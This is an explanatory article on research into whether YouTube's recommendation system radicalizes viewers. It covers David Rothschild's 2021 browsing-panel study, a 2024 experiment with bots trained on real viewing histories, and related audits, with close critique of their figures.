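# David Rothschild and the research on YouTube recommendations and radicalization

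## What was YouTube accused of, and which of the studies are Rothschild's?

In 2018 and 2019, journalists and researchers accused YouTube, Google's video site, of drawing ordinary viewers into political extremism, partly through the software that recommends videos. David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research in New York, helped test the accusation as a co-author of *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021), which analyzed the browsing records of 309,813 Americans. Three of his co-authors later worked without him on *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with automated accounts. Both papers put more weight on viewers' own preferences than on YouTube's recommendations.

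### How recommendations reach a viewer

A recommender is software that chooses which videos to suggest to a user. YouTube explained in 2021 that its suggestions appear mainly on the homepage, which mixes personalized suggestions with subscriptions and news, and in a panel beside the video that is playing. YouTube calls the whole panel "Up next", but researchers often call it the sidebar and use "up next" only for the video at the top.

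The software looks for people whose viewing resembles a user's and suggests other videos those people watched. In YouTube's example, a tennis fan may get jazz videos because other fans of the same tennis videos like jazz. The software also uses clicks, the time a person spends on a video (since 2012), survey ratings, shares, likes and dislikes. According to YouTube's help pages, the next suggestion depends mainly on the video now playing, while the homepage depends mostly on the user's watch history. Somebody who follows a link from another site to a single far-right video may therefore see similar videos in the sidebar immediately, while the homepage should change more slowly.

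### Two accusations

The better-known accusation is that recommendations lead people step by step to more extreme videos. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made it in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, a 2018 essay for The New York Times, where she wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st ...". She said she noticed the pattern while watching Donald Trump's rallies for an article, when YouTube began to suggest and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account, watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, followed the suggestions, and before long was getting videos that blamed the United States government for the September 11 attacks. She saw the same thing outside politics, where videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She argued that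 YouTube earns more from advertising the longer people stay, and that its software apparently recommends more extreme videos than the ones they started with because those keep them watching.

This is thin evidence, and Tufekci partly conceded that when she wrote that good data were hard to get because Google was reluctant to share them. She did not report how many videos she watched or what share of the suggestions were extreme. But she also made an argument that later studies have to address. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food until its customers come to want more of it, and whose managers then say they merely serve what people want. If she is right, the recommender may be responsible even when viewers want extreme videos, because it may have produced that taste.

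A year later, the journalist Kevin Roose told the story of Caleb Cain, a college dropout in West Virginia, in *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (The New York Times, 2019). Cain was looking for help with his life in late 2014 when YouTube suggested a video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian who mixed advice on dating and job interviews with attacks on feminism. Over the next two years, Cain moved from videos by right-wing entertainers to channels that featured avowed white nationalists. He gave Roose his entire YouTube history of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches.

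Roose also described changes to the software, including a later version that used reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the long-run results of its choices, to find suggestions that would expand people's tastes and keep them watching. A YouTube spokesman said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate. Company officials denied that the recommender steered people to extremes and said their internal tests had found the opposite, but they declined to share the data.

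Cain's story does not fit the step-by-step version perfectly, because YouTube's recommendations influenced him but not always toward the extreme. In 2018 his recommendations started to include left-wing creators who borrowed the style of the right, and after watching enough of them he began to doubt what he had believed.

The other accusation is about the people who make the videos. Rebecca Lewis's *Alternative Influence* (2018), a report for the research institute Data & Society, mapped about 65 political commentators on 81 channels by recording who appeared on whose show between January 2017 and April 2018. They ranged from mainstream libertarians and conservatives to open white nationalists, and shared a hostility to feminism, social justice movements and the left. Jordan Peterson, a psychology professor with a best-selling self-help book, had never appeared with the white nationalist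 Richard Spencer, but the anti-feminist YouTuber Carl Benjamin had appeared with both, so a viewer who came for Peterson was two guest appearances away from Spencer. Lewis argued that when hosts introduce such guests as friends, some of the audience's trust in the host passes to the guest.

Lewis thought Tufekci's essay identified a real problem but treated radicalization as a technical matter. She wrote that even if YouTube removed its recommender, this network would still offer a path to the far right. She did not claim to know how many viewers take that path, which she thought needed more empirical research.

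The 2021 paper examined both accusations. For the claim about creators, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used their own label, "anti-woke", for channels defined mainly by their opposition to progressive social movements. They kept "far right" for channels that promote ideologies such as white identitarianism, a form of white nationalism. With these labels, researchers can test the gateway claim by counting whether people who watch anti-woke channels go on to watch far-right ones. The anti-woke category only loosely matches Lewis's network, which included white nationalists, but her point about the recommender still applies. Anti-woke channels could be a gateway even on a site with no recommendations, and a recommender could push people to extremes even if creators never appeared as guests on each other's channels.

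### Why viewing records leave the cause open

Suppose a man watches ten far-right videos in a month and reaches every one by clicking on a recommendation. If he would otherwise have searched for all ten, the recommender didn't change what he watched. If he would otherwise have watched only two, it accounts for the other eight. His viewing record is the same in both cases because it doesn't include the counterfactual, which is what the same user would have watched under a different condition, in this case without recommendations. Roose's article put the recommender's share of all time spent on YouTube at more than 70 percent. That figure has the same limitation, because it measures how people arrive at videos, and some of them would have arrived anyway.

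The problem gets worse over longer periods, because the recommender bases this month's suggestions on what a user watched before, and earlier suggestions may have shaped what the user now likes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call this a feedback loop in their 2024 paper. The loop also affects subscriptions, which look like a cleaner sign of taste. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) points out that people who subscribe to an extreme channel may have first found it through a recommendation.

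Researchers have mostly used two designs. One is the panel study, which records what a sample of real people watch, usually without recording what YouTube recommended to them. Rothschild's 2021 paper is a panel study. This design captures real behavior and can cover years, but it would miss it if YouTube offered people far more extreme videos than they clicked on.

In an audit study, bots or instructed people follow set viewing rules, such as always clicking the top suggestion, while researchers record the recommendations they get. It is less clear how well these recommendations represent what real users get. The researcher Megan Brown told The Markup that bots have no user history, so they show the recommender's default settings rather than what people see day to day. Researchers can give a bot an invented history, but they then risk feeding it far more extreme material than any real person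 watches.

Even a good audit can find that YouTube recommends extreme videos without measuring how those recommendations affect what people watch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues imagine two otherwise identical users, one who clicks only on recommendations and one who ignores them all. The recommender's effect is the difference between what the two users watch, so if their videos are equally slanted, the recommender did not cause the slant, however bad its suggestions look. In their 2024 experiment, they try to measure such a difference by giving bots the histories of real users.

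Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, filled one of the gaps by studying real viewers together with the recommendations they saw. They had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that saved the videos each person watched and the suggestions on each YouTube page. The data still didn't show what these people would have watched without the recommendations.

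### The 2019 changes

YouTube changed its recommender while the argument was going on, so the answer may depend on the year. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules. It tried this first in the United States, on material such as phony miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat. Up to nine outside evaluators rate each video in a selection, and machine learning models built on those ratings sort the rest. In June the company also banned videos that call one group superior in order to justify discrimination. The ban removed videos from the site, so it changed what people could watch as well as what the recommender suggested.

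YouTube has published two figures for the effect on borderline content, both for the United States. *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that by June 2019, the watch time this content got from recommendations had fallen by more than 50 percent. (The same post on Google's India blog says "number of views" instead of watch time.) In December, *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported more than 30 changes since January and an average drop of 70 percent, measured over four weeks in September and October. The later figure covers only recommendations from channels the viewer does not subscribe to, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

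Outsiders have not verified either number. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the company's claims still lacked an independent check against behavioral data, and that the caveat about subscriptions deserved more attention. They do cite simulations of users following YouTube's recommendations, in which problematic videos became rarer over the period, so some decline is believable. The effect on political videos is less clear, because a recommender that dropped flat-earth videos but kept suggesting white nationalist ones could produce the same percentages, depending on which videos the evaluators had marked as borderline.

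The records in the 2021 paper run from January 2016 to December 2019, so they cover three years of the recommender that Tufekci and Roose complained about and the year in which YouTube was changing it. But they don't show what YouTube recommended. The experiment in the 2024 paper did record recommendations, but it tested a later version of the recommender, and the viewing histories in that paper run from October 2021 to December 2022. Outside researchers can no longer run bots on the 2017 recommender.

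Finding no radicalization by recommendations in later data would not rule it out before 2019. Chen and colleagues, whose data come from the second half of 2020, warn that the people most open to extreme videos may have found and subscribed to those channels before 2019. These people would look like viewers who already wanted such videos, even if recommendations had first led them to the channels.

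### Rothschild's part

Rothschild came to the subject from research on public opinion and news. The *CV* on his site, ResearchDMR, lists a doctorate in applied economics from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and a post at Microsoft Research since 2012. Since 2021 he has also been a principal investigator at the Penn Media Accountability Project, which studies how the supply of news and other information affects public opinion and polarization. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Radicalization at a Glance*, the project is part of the Computational Social Science Lab, where the sociologist Duncan Watts also works.

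Watts, Homa Hosseinmardi and Amir Ghasemian worked on both YouTube papers. The 2021 paper appeared that August in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Hosseinmardi led it, followed in the author list by Ghasemian, Aaron Clauset, Markus Mobius, Rothschild and Watts. The 2024 paper, published in PNAS that February, does not list Rothschild as an author. It is by Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian, Miguel Rivera-Lanas, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Robert West and Watts. Ribeiro designed the bots, and Hosseinmardi and Watts wrote the text.

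He nevertheless relies on the experiment. In an October 2024 Undark interview, *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, he said that the algorithm "kind of is pulling you towards the center". The browsing records he helped to analyze contain no recommendations, so they cannot support that statement by themselves, but it matches what his former co-authors reported from their bots.

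## What did four years of browsing records show about radical videos?

Nielsen, a company that measures media audiences, records the desktop web browsing of a panel of Americans. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the records of all panelists who had visited YouTube at least once. Together these people opened videos 21.4 million times over the four years. The records list each page a person visited, on YouTube or elsewhere, and how long it was in the foreground, so the researchers could see which page someone was on just before a video started.

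The records don't include phone use, which is a large gap. In a separate mobile panel, about 40 percent of people visited YouTube in a given month, compared with 20 percent in the desktop panel. The researchers could not rule out that people watch more radical videos on their phones, though they cite other work finding that Americans read and watch more online news on computers.

### Sorting the videos and the viewers

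To find the political videos, the researchers merged two existing lists of channels, one of them from a team led by Ribeiro, who designed the 2024 bots. The merged list had 974 channels in six categories: far left, left, center, anti-woke, right and far right. The researchers gave every video the label of its channel, so a video about fishing on a far-right channel counts as far right, and an interview with a white nationalist on an anti-woke channel counts as anti-woke.

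About 20 percent of the videos were no longer available when the researchers looked them up, in some cases because YouTube had terminated the channel, as it did with InfoWars. Leaving them out would probably have hidden some of the most extreme material. The researchers found the channels of 69,611 missing videos in older datasets and used those videos to train classifiers. These predict a video's category from 96 features, including the other videos in the same session and the politics of the news sites the viewer visited before and after. When comparing a far-right video with another video, the far-right classifier ranked the far-right one higher 97 percent of the time. The researchers accepted only confident predictions, so their counts of political videos are lower bounds.

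These clues create a problem for a later test, which found a link between YouTube viewing and other browsing. If a visit to a far-right news site makes the classifier more likely to label a missing video far right, the labeling itself produces part of that link. The effect may be small, since most videos did not need a guess.

Each month, the researchers also sorted everyone who had watched at least a minute of the labelled channels into six groups by the mix of what they watched. In each group, the typical member spent more than 90 percent of their viewing time on these channels in one category. Because the sorting depends on proportions, a person who watched three minutes of far-right video and no other politics would be in the far-right group that month, while a person who watched an hour of it along with ten hours of mainstream news would not.

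### A stable audience that watched more

News of every kind made up 11 percent of viewing, and the 974 labelled channels made up about 3 percent. About 0.05 percent of users were in the far-right group, compared with 0.63 percent in the left group, the largest. But far-right channels' share of all watch time rose from 0.17 percent in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019. Anti-woke channels' share grew faster, from 0.31 to 1.02 percent, and ended the period higher than that of every other category except the left. In an average month, about 335,000 Americans watched something from a far-right channel and about 764,000 from an anti-woke one.

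The paper's abstract describes far-right viewers as "a small and stable percentage of news consumers". This is a fair description of the number of viewers, which peaked at the end of 2016 and then fell slightly, but not of far-right viewing, which grew by about three quarters. Some of that growth came from news in general, which rose from 8 to 11 percent of watch time over the same years. Far-right channels' share of news viewing also rose, from about 2.1 percent in 2016 to 2.7 percent in 2019, calculated by dividing the far-right share of watch time by the news share.

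The same small audience was watching more. The median time people spent on a far-right video rose from two minutes to three, and the median member of the far-right or anti-woke group watched up to almost twice as much per month as members of the left, center and right groups. Viewing time matters as much as the number of viewers in a study of radicalization, because Tufekci complained partly that YouTube gives people stronger and stronger versions of what they already watch.

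An earlier version of the study, released in November 2020 as *Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube*, put more weight on the growth in far-right viewing. Its abstract reported a "small but growing" echo chamber of far-right viewing whose size, intensity and growth "present real concerns", and said that YouTube accounted for a rising share of these viewers' online news. Like the published paper, it found no evidence that recommendations had caused the growth.

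The change of emphasis may come from the categories. The 2020 abstract does not mention an anti-woke group, which is the group that grew in the published paper's results. The 2020 version was still cited at a US Senate committee hearing on domestic extremism in November 2021, three months after PNAS published the final one, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication (2021).

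### Three tests of the recommender

The records don't include YouTube's recommendations, so the researchers looked for patterns they would expect if recommendations were radicalizing viewers. People would watch more radical material on YouTube than they sought out elsewhere, reach it mostly from other YouTube videos, and watch more of it as a session went on. The researchers said in advance that no single test could prove or rule out an effect.

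The researchers first looked at what the six groups read on other sites. Members of the far-right group were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites, and members of the anti-woke group were 2.2 times as likely. So people who watched far-right videos often also visited far-right sites, which YouTube's recommender doesn't control. This is decent evidence that they liked the material, but it doesn't show how they came to like it. Someone who discovered far-right politics through a YouTube recommendation in 2016 and was reading Breitbart by 2018 would add to the same correlation.

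Next came the referral page, the page a person visited immediately before a video. The table gives the percentage of videos in each category that followed each kind of page. (It leaves out the far left, whose audience was tiny.)

| Category | Another YouTube video | YouTube homepage | Search | External site | Channel page or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 40 | 11 | 10 | 34 | 5 |
| Center | 32 | 9 | 14 | 40 | 5 |
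| Anti-woke | 39 | 12 | 7 | 36 | 6 |
| Right | 38 | 7 | 9 | 40 | 6 |
| Far right | 36 | 8 | 6 | 41 | 9 |

From the far-right row, the researchers conclude that people were about twice as likely to arrive from somewhere other than a YouTube video. This treats the homepage as unrelated to recommendations, although YouTube recommends videos there too. Adding the homepage to "another YouTube video" gives 36 + 8 = 44 percent for far-right videos, so the remaining routes lead by only 56 to 44. The same sum is 51 percent for both left videos (40 + 11) and anti-woke videos. If the recommender had a special tendency to send people to the far right, far-right videos should depend on it more than left ones do, but even with the homepage included, they seem to depend on it less.

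External links account for much of the remaining viewing. When somebody opened a right or far-right video straight after visiting a news site, the site was also right or far-right about half the time, such as Fox News, Breitbart or InfoWars.

This test was meant to set an upper bound on the share of views that the recommender could have caused, but it can miss some of those views when people have several tabs open. Suppose a woman is watching a YouTube video, then opens Breitbart in a second tab and reads it while YouTube autoplays a far-right video in the first. Nielsen records only the page in the foreground, so when she returns to YouTube, the data show a visit to Breitbart followed by a far-right video. The study counts this as an external referral even though the recommender picked the video. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the "another video" share a lower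 bound on arrivals from other videos, which means it can't serve as an upper bound on the share of views the recommender caused.

The 44 percent figure can also overstate the influence of recommendations, since some people who clicked on one would have found the video anyway. It is best taken as a rough estimate of how often a recommendation could have been the last step before a far-right video. It leaves out earlier steps, such as a recommendation that introduced someone to a channel whose videos they now open from links on other sites.

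Finally, the researchers examined when people watched far-right videos within a session. They counted a session as over when a user opened no new YouTube page within 60 minutes of opening a video, or within 10 minutes of opening any other page on the site. They then gave each video a position from 0 for the first to 1 for the last, so the sixth video in a session of 21 gets (6 − 1)/(21 − 1) = 0.25. If recommendations push people toward extremes, far-right videos should be concentrated near 1. In sessions of at least 20 videos, they were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. In longer sessions, every political category, including the far right, made up a smaller share.

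This is good evidence against the idea that people start with ordinary politics, let YouTube play, and end up watching white nationalists the same evening. There was also little opportunity for that to happen, because 80 percent of sessions contained a single video. The test provides much weaker evidence against slower changes like Cain's, which took two years. Homepage recommendations could draw people to the far right over several months without producing any rise within sessions, because a far-right video recommended there will often be the first one in a session.

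Hosseinmardi and colleagues stress that their results describe the population and reveal little about particular people or small groups. Cain may well have been radicalized in the way Roose described. Hosseinmardi told the Annenberg School for Communication that the public takes stories like Cain's as proof of a systematic problem with the algorithm, and the study was designed to look for one.

### Do anti-woke channels lead to the far right?

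The gateway claim is easier to check with these records, because it is about what people watch over time and does not require knowing what YouTube recommended. The researchers calculated how likely a member of each group was to be in each other group a month later. They found that 2 percent of the anti-woke group moved to the far right, compared with 4 percent of the right, 1 percent of the center and close to zero from the left. A larger share moved the other way, with 6 percent of the far-right group moving to anti-woke. Anti-woke viewers who changed groups were more likely to move to the left, center or right than to the far right. The researchers conclude that the evidence does not support the gateway claim, and that anti-woke channels are better seen as a popular category of their own.

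That conclusion is slightly stronger than the numbers support. The left group was more than ten times the size of the far-right group, so more people would end up there even if they moved at random. The percentages also have different bases. If the anti-woke group was three times as large as the far-right group, 2 percent of the first would be the same number of people as 6 percent of the second. If the 2 percent monthly rate held steady for a year and nobody left the anti-woke group for anywhere else, about a fifth of its members would spend time in the far-right group. The real figure must be lower, because people do leave for other groups or stop watching politics, and some of the movement is noise from people who watch only a few minutes a month. The records do rule out anti-woke channels as the main route to the far right, since people move there from the right group at twice the rate,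 but anti-woke channels could still have a smaller effect.

They also can't show whether the part of Lewis's argument that involves guests is right. A viewer who picks up white nationalist ideas from interviews on an anti-woke channel, but never watches a far-right channel, is still counted in the anti-woke group.

The researchers also examined whether watching a burst of one kind of video predicts watching more of it later. They defined a burst as at least two, three or four videos from the same category in one session. They compared each person's daily viewing of that category before and after their first burst. They then subtracted the change among people who had never watched more than one such video per session, matched on past browsing, demographics, education, income and politics.

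After a burst of four far-right videos, people watched about 31 seconds more far-right video per day (plus or minus 19.5 seconds) than the comparison group, or roughly 15 minutes more per month. The increase after anti-woke bursts was almost twice as large as for the other categories. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people who watch four far-right videos in a row probably already had a growing interest in them, and matching on past behavior can't correct for that. The 2024 experiment later tested the causal effect of bursts.

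### A study that recorded the recommendations

The most important thing missing from the 2021 data is the recommendations that people saw and ignored. The browser extension that Chen and colleagues gave to 1,181 Americans in 2020 recorded those too. Chen and colleagues, who thank Rothschild among others for comments, recruited extra heavy YouTube users and extra people who had scored high on racial resentment or hostile sexism in an earlier survey, then weighted the results to resemble the country. Their "alternative" channels roughly correspond to the anti-woke category and their "extremist" channels to the far right. The match is loose, since a quarter of the time people spent on alternative channels went to Joe Rogan's.

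YouTube rarely suggested alternative or extremist videos beside mainstream news or nonpolitical videos, which made up 96 percent of views, but it often suggested them to people who were already watching them. Beside an extremist video, 54 percent of the suggestions led to alternative or extremist channels, as did 74 percent of the suggestions people followed. These viewers chose such videos more often than they would have by clicking at random, which points to a preference for them, but YouTube also gave them many to choose from.

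Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit hole" events under a strict definition. A person had to follow a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, the video had to be more extreme than the one before it, and the person could not be a subscriber to that channel or any other of its type. These events made up 0.01 percent of all video visits, and those that ended at an extremist video made up 0.002 percent. Extremist videos were 0.51 percent of all views, so about 0.4 percent of extremist views (0.002/0.51) began with such an event. Given the margin of error on the 0.002 percent, that share could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

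This fits Rothschild's remark to Undark that people who come for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare". But rabbit holes look much more common when we count people instead of views. 1.0 percent of participants had at least one rabbit hole event that ended at an extremist video, and 6.1 percent watched any extremist video. So about one in six of the people who saw extremist videos had reached at least one of them through a rabbit hole event. The share of views is much smaller because a few devoted viewers did most of the watching. In this sample, 0.6 percent of participants, or around seven people, were responsible for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. With so few people, that estimate is very uncertain.

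People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent of extremist views, and subscribers to the channel they were watching accounted for 55 percent. *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023), a summary from Nyhan's university, Dartmouth, mistakenly gives the 55 percent as a share of viewers rather than views. Nearly half of extremist views came from outside YouTube, a little above the 41 percent in the 2021 paper, partly because Chen and colleagues included outside search engines. Nyhan told Dartmouth that the findings do not exonerate YouTube, which still hosts these channels for free and steers subscribers to their videos.

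The viewers' attitudes are the best evidence in the study that people went looking for this material. The earlier survey, in late 2018, measured hostile sexism by asking participants whether they agreed with statements such as that women who lose fairly to men typically complain of discrimination. In the researchers' model, someone with the lowest hostile sexism score would watch extremist channels for about five seconds a week in 2020, and someone with the highest score would watch for 51 minutes, although that second estimate ranges from 7 minutes to almost six hours. Racial resentment made no separate difference once the model included hostile sexism, but the two scores were so closely related that their effects are hard to separate.

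The survey came first, so nothing these people watched in 2020 can explain their answers. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube's recommendations may have increased some people's resentment before the survey.

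## What did bots trained on real viewing histories add?

By 2022, findings about YouTube's recommender seemed to conflict. Panel studies like the one Rothschild co-wrote suggested that viewers' own preferences explained what they watched, while audit studies found that the recommendations were politically slanted. Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed their 2024 experiment, which Rothschild did not work on, to separate the effect of preferences from that of recommendations.

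### What the audits found

*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) is the largest audit. The researchers ran 100,000 bots, each of which watched 100 videos from a single political category, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds per video. They then recorded each bot's homepage and had the bot follow the "up next" video 20 times. They scored a video's politics by looking at the Twitter users who shared it and checking which well-known partisans those users followed.

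The first video on the homepage was very right 65.5 percent of the time for the very-right bots, and very left 58 percent of the time for the very-left bots. Following the up-next recommendations made little difference to how extreme the videos were. Among the very-right videos that very-right bots watched, the average score rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1. Those videos score at least 0.6 by definition, which limited how much the average could change.

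Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from 4,150 "problematic" channels, a broad list that includes white nationalists and QAnon believers but also socialists. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2 percent after one video to 2.5 percent after ten, and 36 percent of bots encountered at least one. The researchers had written in the abstract of an earlier preprint, which borrowed the title of Tufekci's essay, that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". In the published abstract, they wrote that they found no meaningful increase in ideological extremity.

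In *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022), Brown, Bisbee and colleagues used real people instead of bots. According to Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, 527 people logged in to their own YouTube accounts in fall 2020 and followed a fixed rule for 20 steps, such as always clicking the third suggestion. Liberals and conservatives ended up with slightly different recommendations, and everybody's moved somewhat to the right. Fourteen people, about 3 percent, fell into a rabbit hole, which the researchers defined as a narrow set of recommendations more extreme than 95 percent of all recommendations in the study.

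In *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues also used bots but came to the opposite conclusion about which way the recommendations lean. Part of the disagreement may come from how each team scored the videos, since there is no standard way to do it.

Brown's team attributed mild echo chambers to the recommender in the 2022 version of its paper, but mostly to users in the 2026 version, *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026). The sample grew to 1,639 people, and some of them could click whatever interested them most. Republicans got more conservative recommendations than other people when they could choose, but not when everyone followed fixed rules. This is good evidence that choice matters, although it comes from one session per person and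 a convenience sample.

### The amplification paradox

If YouTube recommends extreme videos, why don't recommendations account for more of the viewing? Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, call this the amplification paradox and offer an explanation based on a simulation. (Horta Ribeiro and West later worked on the 2024 experiment.)

Their model has 600 users, whose politics range from left to right, and 600 videos in five political categories. Far-left and far-right videos appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender finds the ten users whose viewing histories are most like a given user's and suggests 20 videos based on what those ten watched.

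In one simulation, users who pick suggestions at random, much as an audit bot would, see more and more far-left and far-right videos wherever they start. If they start with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13 percent to 17 percent in 20 steps. Even this drift is modest, since far-right videos make up 12.5 percent of the model's catalog (75 of 600).

In the other simulation, users are likelier to pick the videos they value more. To judge whether the recommender amplifies a category, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues calculate how much of it the user would watch with the whole catalog to choose from and no recommender:

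share without a recommender = value of the category's videos to the user ÷ value of all videos to the user

If that share is 25 percent for left videos and the user ends up watching 50 percent left videos, the recommender has amplified them. Far-left and far-right videos never exceeded their share. Most users ignored them when they came up, and the recommender learned from this. The result depends on how niche the videos are, not on their politics, so the researchers expect the same pattern for videos about Japanese carpentry.

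The model shows that the audits and the panel studies can both be right, but not that this is what happens on YouTube. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare it to an existence proof, because they tried only one set of parameters and wanted to know whether a simple model could produce both results. They also gave every user fixed tastes, so nobody in the simulation can come to like far-right videos by watching them, although Tufekci uses her restaurant comparison to argue that people will.

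### How the experiment worked

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used Nielsen's desktop panel to find 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, and divided their viewing records into 24,871 histories of 120 videos each. About two thirds of these histories were almost entirely centrist, and only 1.12 percent included heavy far-right viewing.

The researchers chose 125 histories for the main experiment, 32 of them centrist and 93 from far-right viewers (35 light, 41 medium and 17 heavy). The far-right histories came from a pool of 90 people, so some people must have supplied more than one. The researchers sorted the histories using only the first 60 videos. Choosing people for what they watched later would have built the result into the sample.

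For each history, four bots with their own Google accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The three counterfactual bots stopped copying the person and followed fixed rules:

- always play the up next video
- play a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar
- play a random video from the top 15 on the homepage

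The researchers repeated this up to three times per history, because YouTube doesn't give identical accounts identical recommendations. They had 1,304 bot runs in total, each 120 videos long.

They scored each video by its channel's position on a left-right scale, which other researchers had computed partly from Reddit data. The scores have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08. Channels within one standard deviation of zero count as center, those one to two standard deviations to the right count as right, and those farther to the right count as far right. The 2021 paper defined the far right by ideology instead. A channel with a very Republican audience might pass the 2024 cutoff without promoting white nationalism, so the experiment is better evidence about partisanship than about extremism.

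### What the bots watched

The main measure is the gap between the person and the bot:

preference = partisan score of what the real user watched − partisan score of what the rule-following bot watched

For a far-right viewer, a positive number means the bot ended up closer to the center. On average, all three kinds of counterfactual bot did, and the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. For centrist viewers, all four bots stayed near zero, with effect sizes below 0.2, which is small by the usual convention.

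The researchers also fitted a regression to predict the gap at each step of the second half:

preference = constant + a × step + b × center videos + c × right videos + d × far-right videos

The three video counts come from the first 60 videos. The published coefficients are:

| | Up next | Random sidebar | Random homepage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Each further step (a) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
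| Each center video (b) | −0.001 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| Each right video (c) | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Each far-right video (d) | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Up next would be a big change for somebody whose first 60 videos were 40 far-right and 20 right ones. The predicted gap is 0.029 + 40 × 0.003 = 0.149, or almost two standard deviations. The far-right range starts at two standard deviations (0.16), so this gap is nearly the distance from the edge of that range to zero, the middle of the center range.

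These figures are rough because the coefficients are rounded to three decimals and the calculation multiplies the rounding error by 40. A coefficient printed as 0.003 could be from 0.0025 to 0.0035, which puts the gap between about 0.13 and 0.17. The regression also explains only 3 to 7 percent of the variation in the gap, so it is a poor guide to any single viewer's gap.

The coefficients give implausible results for centrists. With 60 center videos, the up next gap is 0.029 − 60 × 0.001 = −0.031, which would mean that up next moved a centrist slightly to the right. The same calculation for the random sidebar gives +0.076, nearly a full standard deviation in the other direction, although the direct comparison found only small differences for centrists. The sidebar coefficient also contradicts the paper's statement that more center videos go with a smaller gap. The direct comparison between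 groups is better evidence than these numbers, which need to be checked against the supplementary tables or the unrounded estimates before they are used.

The zeros for each further step suggest that the gap did not grow or shrink as the bots went on, which is important for the rabbit-hole claim. Rounding could still hide a change of up to 0.03 over 60 videos, a bit over a third of a standard deviation. That is small next to the 0.149 in the example, but as large as the up next constant.

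### Bursts and forgetting

The 2021 paper found that people who watched several far-right videos in a row watched more of them afterward, but it couldn't establish whether the recommender was responsible. In the new experiment, the gap between person and bot was wider after bursts of two, three or four far-right videos. The exception was up-next recommendations after bursts of two, where the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst signals a change in what the person wants, rather than a sudden increase in how many such videos the recommender offers.

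The first half of that conclusion fits the data better than the second. A growing gap shows that the person's viewing changed more than the recommendations did, but the recommendations may also have become more partisan. Suppose that after a burst, the score of the recommended videos rises from 0.02 to 0.05 and the score of what the person watches rises from 0.05 to 0.12. The gap grows from 0.03 to 0.07, even though both scores have risen.

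Another experiment tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when somebody loses interest in the far right. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from one of 44 far-right histories and then switched to the history of a random centrist. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, however long the earlier history was. The homepage became moderate on average after about 30 centrist videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. The homepage changed more slowly when the far-right history was longer.

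In Reissman and Gardiner's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi explained that the homepage depends more on a person's preferences and the sidebar more on the video now playing. This matches YouTube's own description. Brown and colleagues similarly found that the current video strongly predicted the next recommendations and that the influence of earlier videos faded quickly.

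Many people would need weeks to watch the thirty videos it takes to clear the sidebar, though, since the researchers describe their bot runs as several months of normal use. The bots also never clicked on the far-right videos that remained on the homepage. A person trying to give up such videos might click on them, which would signal YouTube to keep suggesting them.

### Does the gap measure preference?

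The experiment compares a real user with a bot that follows the recommender's suggestions, not YouTube with and without a recommender. The bot that copied the real user replayed videos that the person had watched on ordinary YouTube, probably including some that YouTube had suggested. Hosseinmardi told Analytics at Wharton (2024) that only the platforms could create the conditions to observe people without algorithmic influence. Her team therefore did the reverse and simulated users who had no preferences.

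More seriously, earlier recommendations may have shaped the preferences. Suppose recommendations raised the average score of a woman's viewing from 0.05 in 2018 to 0.15 in 2022. The experiment would start from her 2022 history. If the up next bot then averaged 0.07, her measured preference would be 0.08 and the recommender would count as moderating. Yet the bot's videos would still be further right, on average, than what she watched in 2018.

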